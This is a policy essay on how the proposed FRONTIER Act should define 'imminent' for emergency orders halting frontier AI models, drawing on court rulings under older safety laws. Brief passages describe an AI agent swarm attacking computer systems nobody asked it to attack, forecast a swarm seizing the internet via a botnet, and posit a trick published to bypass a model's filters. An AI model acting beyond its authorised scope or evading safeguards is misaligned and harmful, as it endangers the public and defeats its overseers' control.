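"Imminent" appeared in AI proposals well before 2026, usually with less at stake. One exception was an April 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. The bill proposed a new federal agency with emergency powers "to address imminent AI threats", according to the group's announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *RTFB* (2024). The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the government had to be ready to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency.

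That proposal gave the government ways to stop a dangerous model without using emergency powers. Developers of "high-concern" systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possessing the weights and deployment, and the agency could have refused a permit because of a danger that was years away. A strict definition of "imminent" is less of a drawback in a law of this kind, since it only limits how the government acts in a crisis. The FRONTIER Act has no permits for models, so a strict definition would leave the government with fewer ways to stop a dangerous model.

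California's vetoed SB 1047 used "imminent" in its enforcement clause without defining it there. The state's Attorney General could have sought certain civil penalties if a violation caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or if it constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The state could therefore have punished a dangerous violation before anyone was hurt, but the Attorney General would still have had to prove the violation in court.

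SB 53, the California law that followed, uses "imminent" to set a reporting deadline. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The FRONTIER Act has a similar 24-hour deadline for contacting a law enforcement agency, alongside its ordinary 72-hour deadline. The similarity is unsurprising, since Bullock found that parts of the June discussion draft copied SB 53's transparency rules "almost verbatim".

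The special definition does not apply to the 24-hour report, because Congress would be defining "imminent catastrophic risk" and not "imminent" by itself. Danger to one person is enough to trigger the report, and the ordinary meaning of "imminent" works well here. If an agent has taken control of a chemical plant's valves, the developer should call the police because someone may die that day. Although "imminent" modifies "risk" in this clause too, almost everyone would take it to mean that death or injury could come soon.

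A developer disputing an emergency order could use this. It would argue that people commonly write "imminent risk of death" when they mean that death is near, so the position of the adjective proves little, and that the drafters presumably had one idea of imminence throughout. The Secretary would reply that the drafters defined only one of the phrases because they wanted the two to differ. That is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the definition did not consist partly of a synonym for "imminent".

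Vagueness also does less damage in a reporting rule than in an emergency order. A developer who is unsure whether a risk is imminent can call the police, and an unnecessary call does little harm. If the same doubt arises over an emergency order, a widely used model could be off the market for weeks, or keep running while an attack is on the way.

### Commentary on the wording

Lawyers and policy analysts have paid little attention to the definition so far. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act and says the Commerce Department would intervene "only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk". He wants to correct the bill's thresholds for company size and compute, but not its definition of "imminent". If every existing catastrophic risk counts as imminent, though, this limit is much weaker than King suggests.

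Bullock reviewed the June discussion draft, which predated the sponsors' addition of emergency orders. Its auditing rules did not make clear what would happen if a developer's safety measures were inadequate. The government could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor, but might be unable to make it follow the auditor's advice. Bullock wanted stronger federal powers and much narrower preemption of state laws. The sponsors changed both, and according to King, Bullock then called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Someone could agree with Bullock and still think the definition needs work, since a bill that creates an unclear power may be better than one that creates none.

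Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, lists the meaning of "imminent" among the details on which Anthropic's draft bill "will be won or lost", along with the burden of proof and who may apply to the court. Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, does not suggest a definition.

Congress may vote on a different bill instead. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill, which sources described as the only viable option before 2027. As Senate majority leader, Thune can bring a bill to the floor, which neither Obernolte nor Trahan can do in the House. The senators were still drafting the bill then, so they could define "imminent" more carefully or choose another word.

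## How do older safety laws define imminent danger, and how have courts read them?

Congress has used "imminent" in safety laws for more than fifty years, and judges have applied it to coal mines, pesticides, buried waste and painkillers. Several of these laws define a danger as imminent if it could do serious harm before the government's ordinary procedure has dealt with it. The FRONTIER Act does not define the word this way.

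### Harm that would come before the ordinary procedure ends

When an inspector finds a workplace hazard, the Labor Department normally issues a citation and gives the employer a deadline for fixing it. The employer can contest the citation, which may take many months. For more urgent hazards, Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, now in the U.S. Code as *Injunction proceedings* (2022), lets the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court to stop any practice that could reasonably be expected to kill or badly injure someone "immediately or before the imminence of such danger can be eliminated" by normal enforcement. An unsupported trench with cracking walls meets this test because it may bury someone before the deadline, but noise that will damage workers' hearing over ten years does not, because a citation can deal with it in time.

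The Mine Act defines an imminent danger as a condition or practice that one could reasonably expect to kill or seriously injure someone "before such condition or practice can be abated", so the test depends partly on how long a repair takes. An inspector who finds such a danger orders everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix it, without asking a court first. If the mine operator contests the order, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) applies the definition.

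In the 1970s, a coal company argued that a danger was not imminent because it had already taken its miners out of the area. An appeals court disagreed. It considered what could happen if normal mining continued before the company fixed the fault, so a company could not avoid an order by stopping work shortly before the inspector wrote it.

Operators sometimes win these disputes. In *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991), FMSHRC cancelled an order issued over poor visibility because the Labor Department had not proved an imminent threat to miners. The U.S. Code also sets out a slower route under the Mine Act for conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but that existing technology cannot fix. This route involves notice to the operator, further investigation and a formal decision by the Secretary.

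The pesticide law (the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act) measures imminence by the time a legal proceeding takes. To ban a pesticide, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must go through cancellation proceedings, but it can suspend the product in the meantime if there is an "imminent hazard". *U.S.C. Title 7 AGRICULTURE* (2020) defines this as a situation in which continued use "during the time required for cancellation proceeding" would be likely to have unreasonable adverse effects on the environment, which includes people. Whether an effect is unreasonable depends partly on the pesticide's benefits.

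Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act covers other chemicals, which EPA usually restricts by issuing a rule. If a chemical is likely to cause serious or widespread injury before a final rule "can protect against such risk", in the words of the U.S. Code, the agency can go straight to court. EPA must ignore costs in these cases. It hardly used this power in the law's first two decades.

| Law | When the harm must be likely | Who can stop the activity |
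|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Immediately, or before normal enforcement can remove the danger | A court, at the Secretary of Labor's request |
| Mine Act | Before the operator can fix the condition | A mine inspector |
| Pesticide law | During cancellation proceedings | The head of EPA |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Before a final rule can protect people | A court, at EPA's request |

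*Imminent hazards*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets transport officials go to court over a hazardous cargo if there is a substantial likelihood that someone will die or suffer severe injury before a formal proceeding can end.

Under this method, how soon harm must occur to count as "imminent" depends on how fast the government works. If it takes two years to cancel a pesticide, harm that will occur in 18 months is imminent, but it would no longer qualify if Congress cut the process to six months. A slow agency therefore has more emergency power than a fast one. The power is meant to protect people while they wait, and they need more protection when the wait is longer, even though this can look like a reward for slowness.

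### A year or two of pesticide use

In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide how long a wait the pesticide law allowed. An environmental group had challenged EPA's refusal to suspend two related insecticides, aldrin and dieldrin. EPA had begun to cancel their registrations because of doubts about their safety, but thought the public could wait for the outcome. Farmers mostly put the chemicals into the ground, where they spread little, and total use was falling.

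The judges considered how long the public would wait for a final decision. An expert committee could take up to 120 days, EPA had another 90 to decide, the manufacturer had 60 to object, and EPA had a further 90 after a public hearing. Those periods total 360 days, not counting the hearing itself or any appeal. The court warned against limiting "imminent hazard" to a crisis. It was enough to show a "substantial likelihood that serious harm will be experienced during the year or two" that the process would realistically take.

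EPA's test was also broad, allowing the agency to declare an imminent hazard "at any point in a chain of events" that might end in harm. The Food and Drug Administration's rule, as published by FindLaw, is almost identical. The judges accepted most of EPA's reasoning about aldrin and dieldrin but had more trouble with its one sentence on cancer, and sent the decision back to the agency. Later that year Congress added the comparison with cancellation proceedings to the statute. EPA suspended both chemicals in 1974, and the court upheld the suspension in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A.* (1975).

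By then EPA was moving against two more insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane. In July 1975 its head, Russell Train, announced an end to most production of both, citing "an imminent human cancer hazard," according to EPA's *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk* (1975). The administrative law judge who heard the evidence advised against a suspension because he would not find that the chemicals were "conclusively" carcinogenic even in laboratory animals. Train overruled him 12 days later.

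In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit sided with Train. EPA had five mouse studies and one rat study, and had shown that residues of the chemicals were widespread in human food and tissue. Nobody had shown that either chemical had given a person cancer. The judges held that EPA needed substantial but not conclusive evidence, and that once it had made a basic case, the manufacturer had to show that its products were safe.

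Cancer often appears decades after exposure, so few of the feared deaths could have occurred in the one or two years before the hearings ended. The ruling makes sense only if exposure itself counts as the harm. People would absorb the chemicals during that time, and a later ban could not remove the resulting risk.

Train's order was also less drastic than the word "imminent" suggests. He let manufacturers keep producing the chemicals for use on corn for another seven months, and exempted some minor uses whose benefits he thought outweighed the risk. He also allowed the sale and use of existing stocks. The court accepted the delay for corn but told EPA to reconsider its decision on stocks, because the agency had not asked how much was left or whether anyone could collect it.

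### A threat today, an injury later

The main federal law on hazardous waste, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), lets EPA act on waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". This power is in section 7003, which the U.S. Code titles *Imminent hazard*. The law does not compare the danger with any procedure. Another section lets private citizens sue over the same kind of danger.

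The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted these words in *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996). In 1988, KFC Western found oil in the soil beneath a fried chicken restaurant it owned in Los Angeles. The company spent $211,000 removing the soil and, three years later, sued the land's former owners to recover the money, arguing that the soil had been an imminent danger before the cleanup.

All nine justices ruled against the company. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor used a definition from a 1934 dictionary, under which an endangerment is imminent only if it "threaten[s] to occur immediately". Waste already removed could not meet that definition. But she also quoted with approval an appeals court's statement that the threat must be "present now, although the impact of the threat may not be felt until later".

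The two statements are consistent because "imminent" describes the endangerment, or exposure to danger. If a leaking tank will poison a well in five years unless someone acts now, the neighbours are already in danger. The law's notice rule supports this reading. A citizen must usually give 90 days' notice before suing, which would be strange if "imminent" meant that someone would be hurt within days.

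Lower courts have followed the broader part of the opinion. In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), two environmental groups sued over mercury in a river downstream from a chemical plant. They asked the court to make the company pay for an independent study of the danger, and admitted that a cleanup might prove unnecessary or impossible. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld an order for the study. The court required the groups to show a near-term threat and a reasonable prospect of serious harm, but not that the harm was certain or would appear soon. In a New Jersey case over industrial waste, neighbours won an order for a full cleanup even though the company had already put temporary protections in place.

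The Maine order shows why judges could read "imminent" broadly. It made a company pay for a study, and if the study proved unnecessary, the company would lose some money. If the same words had allowed EPA to close every plant with polluted ground beneath it, judges might have read them more narrowly.

### Probability against severity

Two cases from the 1970s also deal with dangers that are unlikely but terrible. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), a company in Minnesota was dumping about 67,000 tons of mining waste a day into Lake Superior. Asbestos-like fibres from the waste reached Duluth's drinking water. Doctors knew that inhaling asbestos had caused cancer in workers, but they did not know whether drinking it could. A trial judge ordered the plant to close at once.

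The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, could not say that harm was more likely than not. It still held that the discharge endangered public health, because the possible harm was serious and there was reasonable medical concern about it. But it found that the danger was not imminent. It required the company to stop polluting the lake, but gave it reasonable time to move its waste to land and let the plant stay open.

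The other case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, concerned lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let EPA restrict fuel additives that would "endanger" public health, and EPA ordered refiners to cut lead content in stages. In 1975, three judges of the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because EPA had not established that lead from cars was causing a significant health hazard. The full court reversed them in 1976, holding that danger depends on both probability and severity, and that more of one can make up for less of the other. EPA guidance on air pollution emergencies cites the 1976 decision as support for acting before any harm has occurred.

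The same court repeated the principle for greenhouse gases in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. E.P.A.* (2012), holding that EPA did not have to set a minimum level of risk or harm. Either a small chance of a great harm or a large chance of a smaller one could be enough. The FRONTIER Act leaves open whether a tiny chance of an enormous disaster is material, and the court's approach would support treating it as material.

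Neither "endanger" in the Clean Air Act nor the corresponding word in the water law means that harm is near. Severity can compensate for a low probability, but it does not make the harm imminent. The judges in *Reserve Mining* treated severity and imminence separately, finding the possible harm severe enough to justify action but still allowing the company time.

Courts also limit how speculative a danger can be. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's decision to list two "forever chemicals", PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances under the federal cleanup law. EPA had relied on extensive studies linking them to cancer and developmental delays. The law covers substances that "may" present a substantial danger, and the judges held that EPA did not have to prove that danger was certain. But according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating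 PFOA and PFOS*, they also required a risk that was "serious and real, not hypothesized".

### How Congress narrowed the drug enforcement power

Anyone who makes, ships, prescribes or dispenses controlled drugs in the United States needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). To revoke one, the DEA normally issues an order to show cause, which requires the holder to explain why it should keep the registration. An administrative judge can then hold a hearing and make a recommendation, and the head of the agency decides. A business can keep selling painkillers during this process. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found in 2019 that the final decision alone had taken nearly ten months on average since 2010.

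The DEA can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops a business before any hearing, if there is an "imminent danger to the public health or safety". The statute did not define those words until April 2016, when President Obama signed the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act. According to the National Law Review, both chambers of Congress had passed it by unanimous consent.

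To suspend a registration immediately, the DEA must now show "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur without the suspension. The threat must also result from the business's failure to meet its legal obligations. John Mulrooney, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, and Katherine Legel, his former clerk, wrote in a law review article that the agency would have to connect a company's violations to an impending death, injury or act of abuse, which is difficult in itself. They said it would then have to show that the likelihood was substantial.

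The 2016 definition does not measure the threat against how long the ordinary procedure takes. Suppose investigators think a distributor's careless shipments will probably kill someone in about six months, but revoking its registration will take a year. Under a definition like the one in the pesticide law, the DEA could suspend the distributor because the death would come before the ordinary procedure ended. Under the 2016 definition, the distributor could argue that a death six months away is not an immediate threat. If a court agreed, the DEA could not act in time.

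### Why emergency suspensions fell

The use of suspension orders collapsed, but mostly before the law changed. The inspector general counted the orders by fiscal year, which runs from October to September.

| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
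| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

The best-known explanation is that Congress was to blame. In 2017 The Washington Post and *60 Minutes* reported that the drug industry had lobbied heavily for the new definition. The Post said the definition had made suspension orders almost impossible, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). Mulrooney and Legel, quoted in IPBiz (2017), thought Congress could hardly have done more if it had wanted to end immediate suspensions of distributors. Forty-four attorneys general called the law a "step backward", according to The Washington Times (2017).

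But suspension orders had fallen by more than 90% between 2011 and 2015, when the old wording still applied. The Washington Times (2019) argued that these figures undercut the earlier reporting. The Post's own investigation, carried by the Anchorage Daily News as *Drug enforcement agency retreats in its war on opioids* (2016), had described an earlier cause. Five former supervisors said officials at DEA headquarters had begun delaying and blocking cases. In a 2014 internal report, Mulrooney had called the level of enforcement "stunningly low for a national program".

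The inspector general heard several other explanations, including a court case from February 2012. A federal judge temporarily blocked the suspension of Cardinal Health, a large distributor, because the DEA's evidence did not show him how the company posed an imminent threat. The DEA returned with more evidence later that month and won, in *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder*. But the judge had criticized the agency for cutting corners, and a DEA manager said that suspensions then began to "slow down".

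A former DEA official pointed out that two large operations against Florida pain clinics had inflated the earlier figures. Florida accounted for 65 of the 142 suspension orders from 2010 to 2012, but the other states' total also fell sharply. The inspector general found that investigators and agency lawyers worked together so badly that staff became reluctant to propose suspensions. In 2015, for example, investigators had pictures and text messages showing a doctor was trading opioids for sex with three addicted patients. The lawyers did not authorize a suspension, because the file lacked the prescriptions and the patients' records. Prosecutors later charged the doctor, who pleaded guilty and went to prison.

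The law's effect is hard to isolate. The DEA issued 8 suspension orders for every 100 orders to show cause in both 2015, the last full year before the change, and 2017, the first full year after it. The new wording may have prevented a recovery in suspension orders, since opioid deaths were rising and the DEA was under pressure to act, but the counts are not enough to determine how many orders it would otherwise have issued. The inspector general concluded that there was not yet enough data to judge. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the DEA, thought the main change was that investigators had to hand over evidence quickly, because they could no longer meet the standard if the harm was a year old when they presented a case.

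The new definition affected at least one case. In August 2019 the DEA suspended a small pharmacy in Oak Hill, West Virginia, over its sales of Subutex, a drug that treats opioid addiction but can also be abused. The DEA considered it suspicious that patients paid cash and travelled long distances, often to doctors in Pennsylvania. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, in *Oak Hill Hometown Pharmacy v. Dhillon* (2019), cancelled the suspension after 85 days.

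The judge reasoned that the DEA had not identified one patient who had abused or resold the drug, and he did not accept "an unquantified risk of illegal drug use" as proof of imminent danger. Local clinics were full, which explained the long journeys. Investigators had first visited the pharmacy almost nine months before the suspension, and it had since nearly stopped filling the prescriptions that worried them. He added that closing the pharmacy also endangered addicted patients, who would lose their treatment.

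The judge wrote that Congress had imposed "an even higher threshold", and he required evidence that patients were abusing or reselling the drug at the time of the suspension. The evidence presented was so weak that it might have failed under the old wording too.

### What carries over to frontier models

A Secretary of Commerce who wants to read the FRONTIER Act literally could cite the waste cases. The Act's phrase "a present or impending catastrophic risk" resembles the Supreme Court's idea of a threat that is present now but whose impact comes later. The published weights of a dangerous model are arguably such a threat. A developer could reply that leaking waste spreads without any further human decision, whereas a model usually does nothing dangerous until someone misuses it or it escapes control. The Oak Hill judge also shows that a court may demand much more when an order can shut down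 a business within a day.

Comparing the danger with ordinary procedure is harder to do for AI models. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic has likened the company's draft bill to workplace and chemical safety law, but several of those older laws have a slower process that can also end with the government stopping the activity. A pesticide suspension, for example, lasts until EPA decides whether to cancel the product. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary procedure cannot take a dangerous model off the market. If Congress copied the pesticide law's wording, officials would have to measure the danger against a proceeding that does not exist. Congress would first have to create that proceeding or choose another measure, such as the time a developer needs to repair its safeguards.

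The older cases disagree about whether a company's own precautions can end an imminent danger. Suppose a developer withdraws a model the day before the Secretary issues an order. Under the mining decision, the order could stand, because the test is what would happen if normal use resumed before the company had fixed the fault. Under the pharmacy decision, it might not, because the judge treated the pharmacy's change of practice as evidence that the danger was no longer imminent. The mining rule seems better suited to AI, because a company can put a model back online in minutes, while a pharmacy needs patients and suppliers to resume its old business.

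Most of the older definitions also require that harm be likely, a requirement that catastrophic risks rarely meet. Suppose experts estimate a 2% chance each year that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people, and the ordinary procedure takes 18 months. The chance of an attack in that time is about 3%, which few people would call likely, but the expected toll is about 300 deaths, far more than the single death that can justify clearing a mine. Under the reasoning in the lead case, a Secretary could consider the size of the harm, but the judges were reviewing a rule EPA had issued through its ordinary procedure, not an emergency order.

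The 2% figure would itself be hard to defend. EPA could rely on animal studies and measured residues, and mine inspectors know from past accidents how roofs collapse and gas explodes. Frontier models have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. Evidence about a chemical also stays relevant for longer. In 1975 EPA could still use a rat study from 1959 because heptachlor had not changed. A developer can change a model's filters overnight, so a test from a few months earlier may describe a version that is no longer available.

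## How near must the harm be?

The FRONTIER Act has no slower process for stopping a model that could serve as a measure of nearness, so people have had to find other ways to decide how close a catastrophe must be. Some would wait until harm is likely soon, while others would act on any dangerous condition that exists now. The government could also act at the last good chance to prevent the harm, even if the harm is far off, or act on a more distant danger if it is likely or severe enough. Most people in this debate were arguing about when the government should block a model or slow the whole industry down, and few were trying to define a word in a statute.

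A hypothetical case shows how the answers differ. A company sells access to a model that can break into hospital networks and disable equipment, potentially killing hundreds of patients. Its filters stop nearly all requests for such attacks until a researcher publishes a trick that gets past them. The company needs about six weeks to repair the filters. As far as anyone knows, no gang plans to use the trick.

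### Waiting until harm is likely soon

If the law requires that harm be likely soon, the Secretary of Commerce cannot act against the hospital model, because there is no evidence that an attack is coming. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to this position, if a judge gives "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

This test relies on evidence that a judge can check, such as messages between gang members or malware already inside a hospital's network. But officials may get such evidence very late or not at all. A gang that knows the trick and has access to the model could plan an attack in an afternoon.

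Officials might also know about a weakness for months without being able to act on it. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a model's escape even if it did no harm, but according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the government can still "only act on large events". If those events also had to be imminent, officials would know of even more dangers that they couldn't use the emergency power to address.

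People who would rather wait often argue that the risks are speculative. Anthropic made this argument in a July 2024 letter to a California legislator about SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. At that point the bill would have let the state's Attorney General sue a developer over inadequate safety plans before any catastrophe occurred. Anthropic asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", which meant holding companies responsible for catastrophes they actually caused. It called such catastrophes "still hypothetical" and said the industry was still working out how best to prevent them. It also wanted to drop the new state office that would have overseen developers.

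The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it can pay the damages. A developer with $5 billion could pay for a cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage, so it has a reason to be careful. If the attack did $400 billion of damage, bankruptcy would limit the developer's loss to $5 billion, so it would have little financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster than the smaller one. Legislators narrowed the Attorney General's powers the next month, but the final version still allowed some penalties before any harm occurred.

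Other sceptics also prefer lawsuits after the event. The policy writer Dean Ball's model statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), proposed transparency for frontier systems and a larger role for the common law, the judge-made rules under which injured people sue. Ball also wanted a three-year national "learning period" to avoid "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations". He accepted that ungoverned AI could amplify recklessness and malice. But lawsuits after the event come too late when the harm is too large to compensate, which is also the difficulty with Anthropic's letter.

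Waiting also keeps useful models available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts AI's great potential without really arguing for it.

Even if Amodei is right about the benefits, halting one model would delay them much less than pausing the whole industry. A scientist who loses a model for six weeks can usually switch to a competitor's. A halt does more harm when people depend on that particular model for something urgent. Hospital security staff, for example, might be using it to find the flaws that an attacker would exploit, and an order halting all use would stop them too. In his November essay, Amodei similarly described AI systems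 as likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI.

A recent case supports the fear of political abuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the Trump administration gave no public explanation for the June export controls that took Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, offline. Cato cited this as a reason to examine what the sponsors' June discussion draft would mean for free speech.

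Will Duffield of Cato called an earlier proposal, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would stop speech before it was published. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, replied that he wanted warnings from people who could tell a plainly unconstitutional bill from a questionable one. Duffield's objection is weaker against an emergency order that stops one dangerous model for a few weeks, because the bill's permits would have restricted far more. A court might still have to consider the objection.

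An early trigger also makes it easier for officials to threaten developers. Every model has some weakness, so an official who may halt any model with a known weakness can threaten any developer. The company may give in before there is an order for a court to review. It can more easily refuse if the official needs evidence of an approaching attack. Hashim thinks fear of such threats explains Anthropic's draft. He describes the company as trying to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it.

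### Acting on a danger that exists now

If an existing danger is enough, the Secretary can halt the hospital model on the day the researcher publishes the trick. A literal reading of the FRONTIER Act would allow this, and several of Anthropic's descriptions of what it wants would too. Those descriptions have changed considerably since 2024.

| Date | Statement | What would justify government action |
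|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 | An actual catastrophe |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's policy framework | A significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable and imminent risk |
| October 2026 | Anthony Cimino's defence of the draft | Dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards |
| November 2026 | Dario Amodei's outline for legislation | An unacceptable risk to the public |

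In a 2026 essay, Amodei explained that Anthropic was cautious at first because legislators who wrote detailed rules too early might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. The company therefore supported transparency laws, hoping they would provide evidence of which risks needed stricter rules.

By June, Anthropic had decided that transparency was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. According to the think tank LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the model's cyber capabilities had also motivated her to support the June discussion draft.

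Of Anthropic's statements from 2026, only the draft bill requires the harm to be imminent, and it is the one document in which Anthropic had to write its proposal as law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quotes Amodei as writing in June that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if it does not meet high safety standards. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he extended the idea to training and internal use in November. He also wanted a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

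Cimino defended the draft against critics who said it would make the government prove too much. He wrote that it was meant to let the Commerce Department, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. The hospital model fits that description as soon as the trick is public, but it probably would not meet the draft's own test until somebody was about to use it.

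He compared this power to existing law on urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He wrote that a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, but should apply "a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He also accepted that the standard must not be so high that the power goes unused when it is needed.

Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because he thinks some mistakes with frontier AI may be permanent. He argued that blocking a model has to be a case of "take it down first and we argue about it later". He also pointed out that the workplace safety law partly supports his position, since it lets the Secretary of Labor obtain a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer.

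Mowshowitz thinks the government already takes models down first, as it did with Fable 5, but without a proper procedure. He says the way it did so permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. He would prefer a formal power that the company could quickly challenge in court. He takes the risk of abuse seriously, especially through threats, but thinks Anthropic's draft puts Anthropic's business interests first.

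He is right about the workplace law, but it does not go as far as he wants. The Secretary of Labor still has to persuade a judge, and a restraining order issued without notice lasts at most five days. The FRONTIER Act is closer to his position because a provisional order needs no judge, though the Secretary of Commerce must normally warn the developer first.

Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree partly because they fear different mistakes. If the Secretary wrongly halts a safe model, the company loses a few weeks of sales and its customers lose a tool. If a judge wrongly leaves a dangerous model running, people may die before the government can try again. Leaving a dangerous model running is usually the worse mistake, which favours a low standard of proof for a short halt order. But officials may wrongly halt safe models much more often, because they will see many alarming test results for every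 real catastrophe.

Access to evidence matters too. Mowshowitz argues that the government's only source of information from inside the company will probably be the evaluator, which the company chooses. Hashim says Anthropic's draft would still require the Commerce Department to make its own detailed case for why the model is a risk, separate from anything the evaluator has said. In the hospital example, officials could confirm in an hour that the trick works but might need weeks to learn how many people had used it.

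Taking a model down first still requires a test for which models to take down. If any known way around a filter were enough to justify a takedown, the Secretary could halt most of the industry at any time. Cimino's word "insufficient" would prevent that, but only if someone decides how good safeguards must be. Developers would need to know the standard in advance, so an agency would do better to set it through ordinary rulemaking than during an emergency.

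### Acting at the last good chance

Sometimes the last chance to prevent a harm comes long before the harm itself. Suppose the company plans to publish the hospital model's weights next Tuesday, and no serious attack is likely for a year. Since nobody can recall published weights, a government that must wait until an attack is near will have lost its best means of preventing one. Some governments make a similar argument in international law, claiming that a country may strike first if it would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself.

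This test also gives a reason to wait in some cases. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can switch it off within minutes, so the Secretary might reasonably leave it running, watch for signs of an attack, and act if any appear. Waiting would work only if someone was monitoring the model's use closely enough to notice those signs. It would also work better for a cyberattack that needs the model throughout than for a biological weapon, because someone who has saved the instructions for making a virus no longer needs the model. The last good chance to stop that harm is before the model gives the instructions.

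Amodei's September essay contains a forecast of this kind. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

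Six months is longer than "imminent" ordinarily means, but it may not leave enough time to prepare. Amodei wants to slow development now because research on controlling such systems takes time. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He saw little sense in proposals for a pause in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

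It would be hard to turn this forecast into an emergency order. An order under the FRONTIER Act must identify each model it covers, and the swarm Amodei fears might run on models that companies have not trained yet. Halting today's models would also do little good if other developers carried on. His argument better fits rules on the pace of the whole industry, which is what he proposes.

Stanton reports that Anthropic voluntarily delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. The company said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. The government could hardly have ordered this under a test that required the harm to be near. But the delay makes sense if the last good time to secure a model's weights is before training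 produces them, because after that someone can steal them.

Others doubt that anyone can tell when the last chance will be. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. He originally described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, even though the driver needs to stop. He changed the figure to 85 after reading the November essay, in which Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making future models more capable.

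Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also wants to stop sooner. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. They think making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

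Uncertainty about when it will be too late to prevent the harm is a good reason for caution, but it makes "last good chance" a poor legal test by itself. An official could call any day the last good chance, and a judge would have no way to check. The test works better when it concerns a particular irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. A judge can find out whether a company plans to publish on Tuesday, and can see why an order on Wednesday would come too late.

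### Trading nearness against probability and severity

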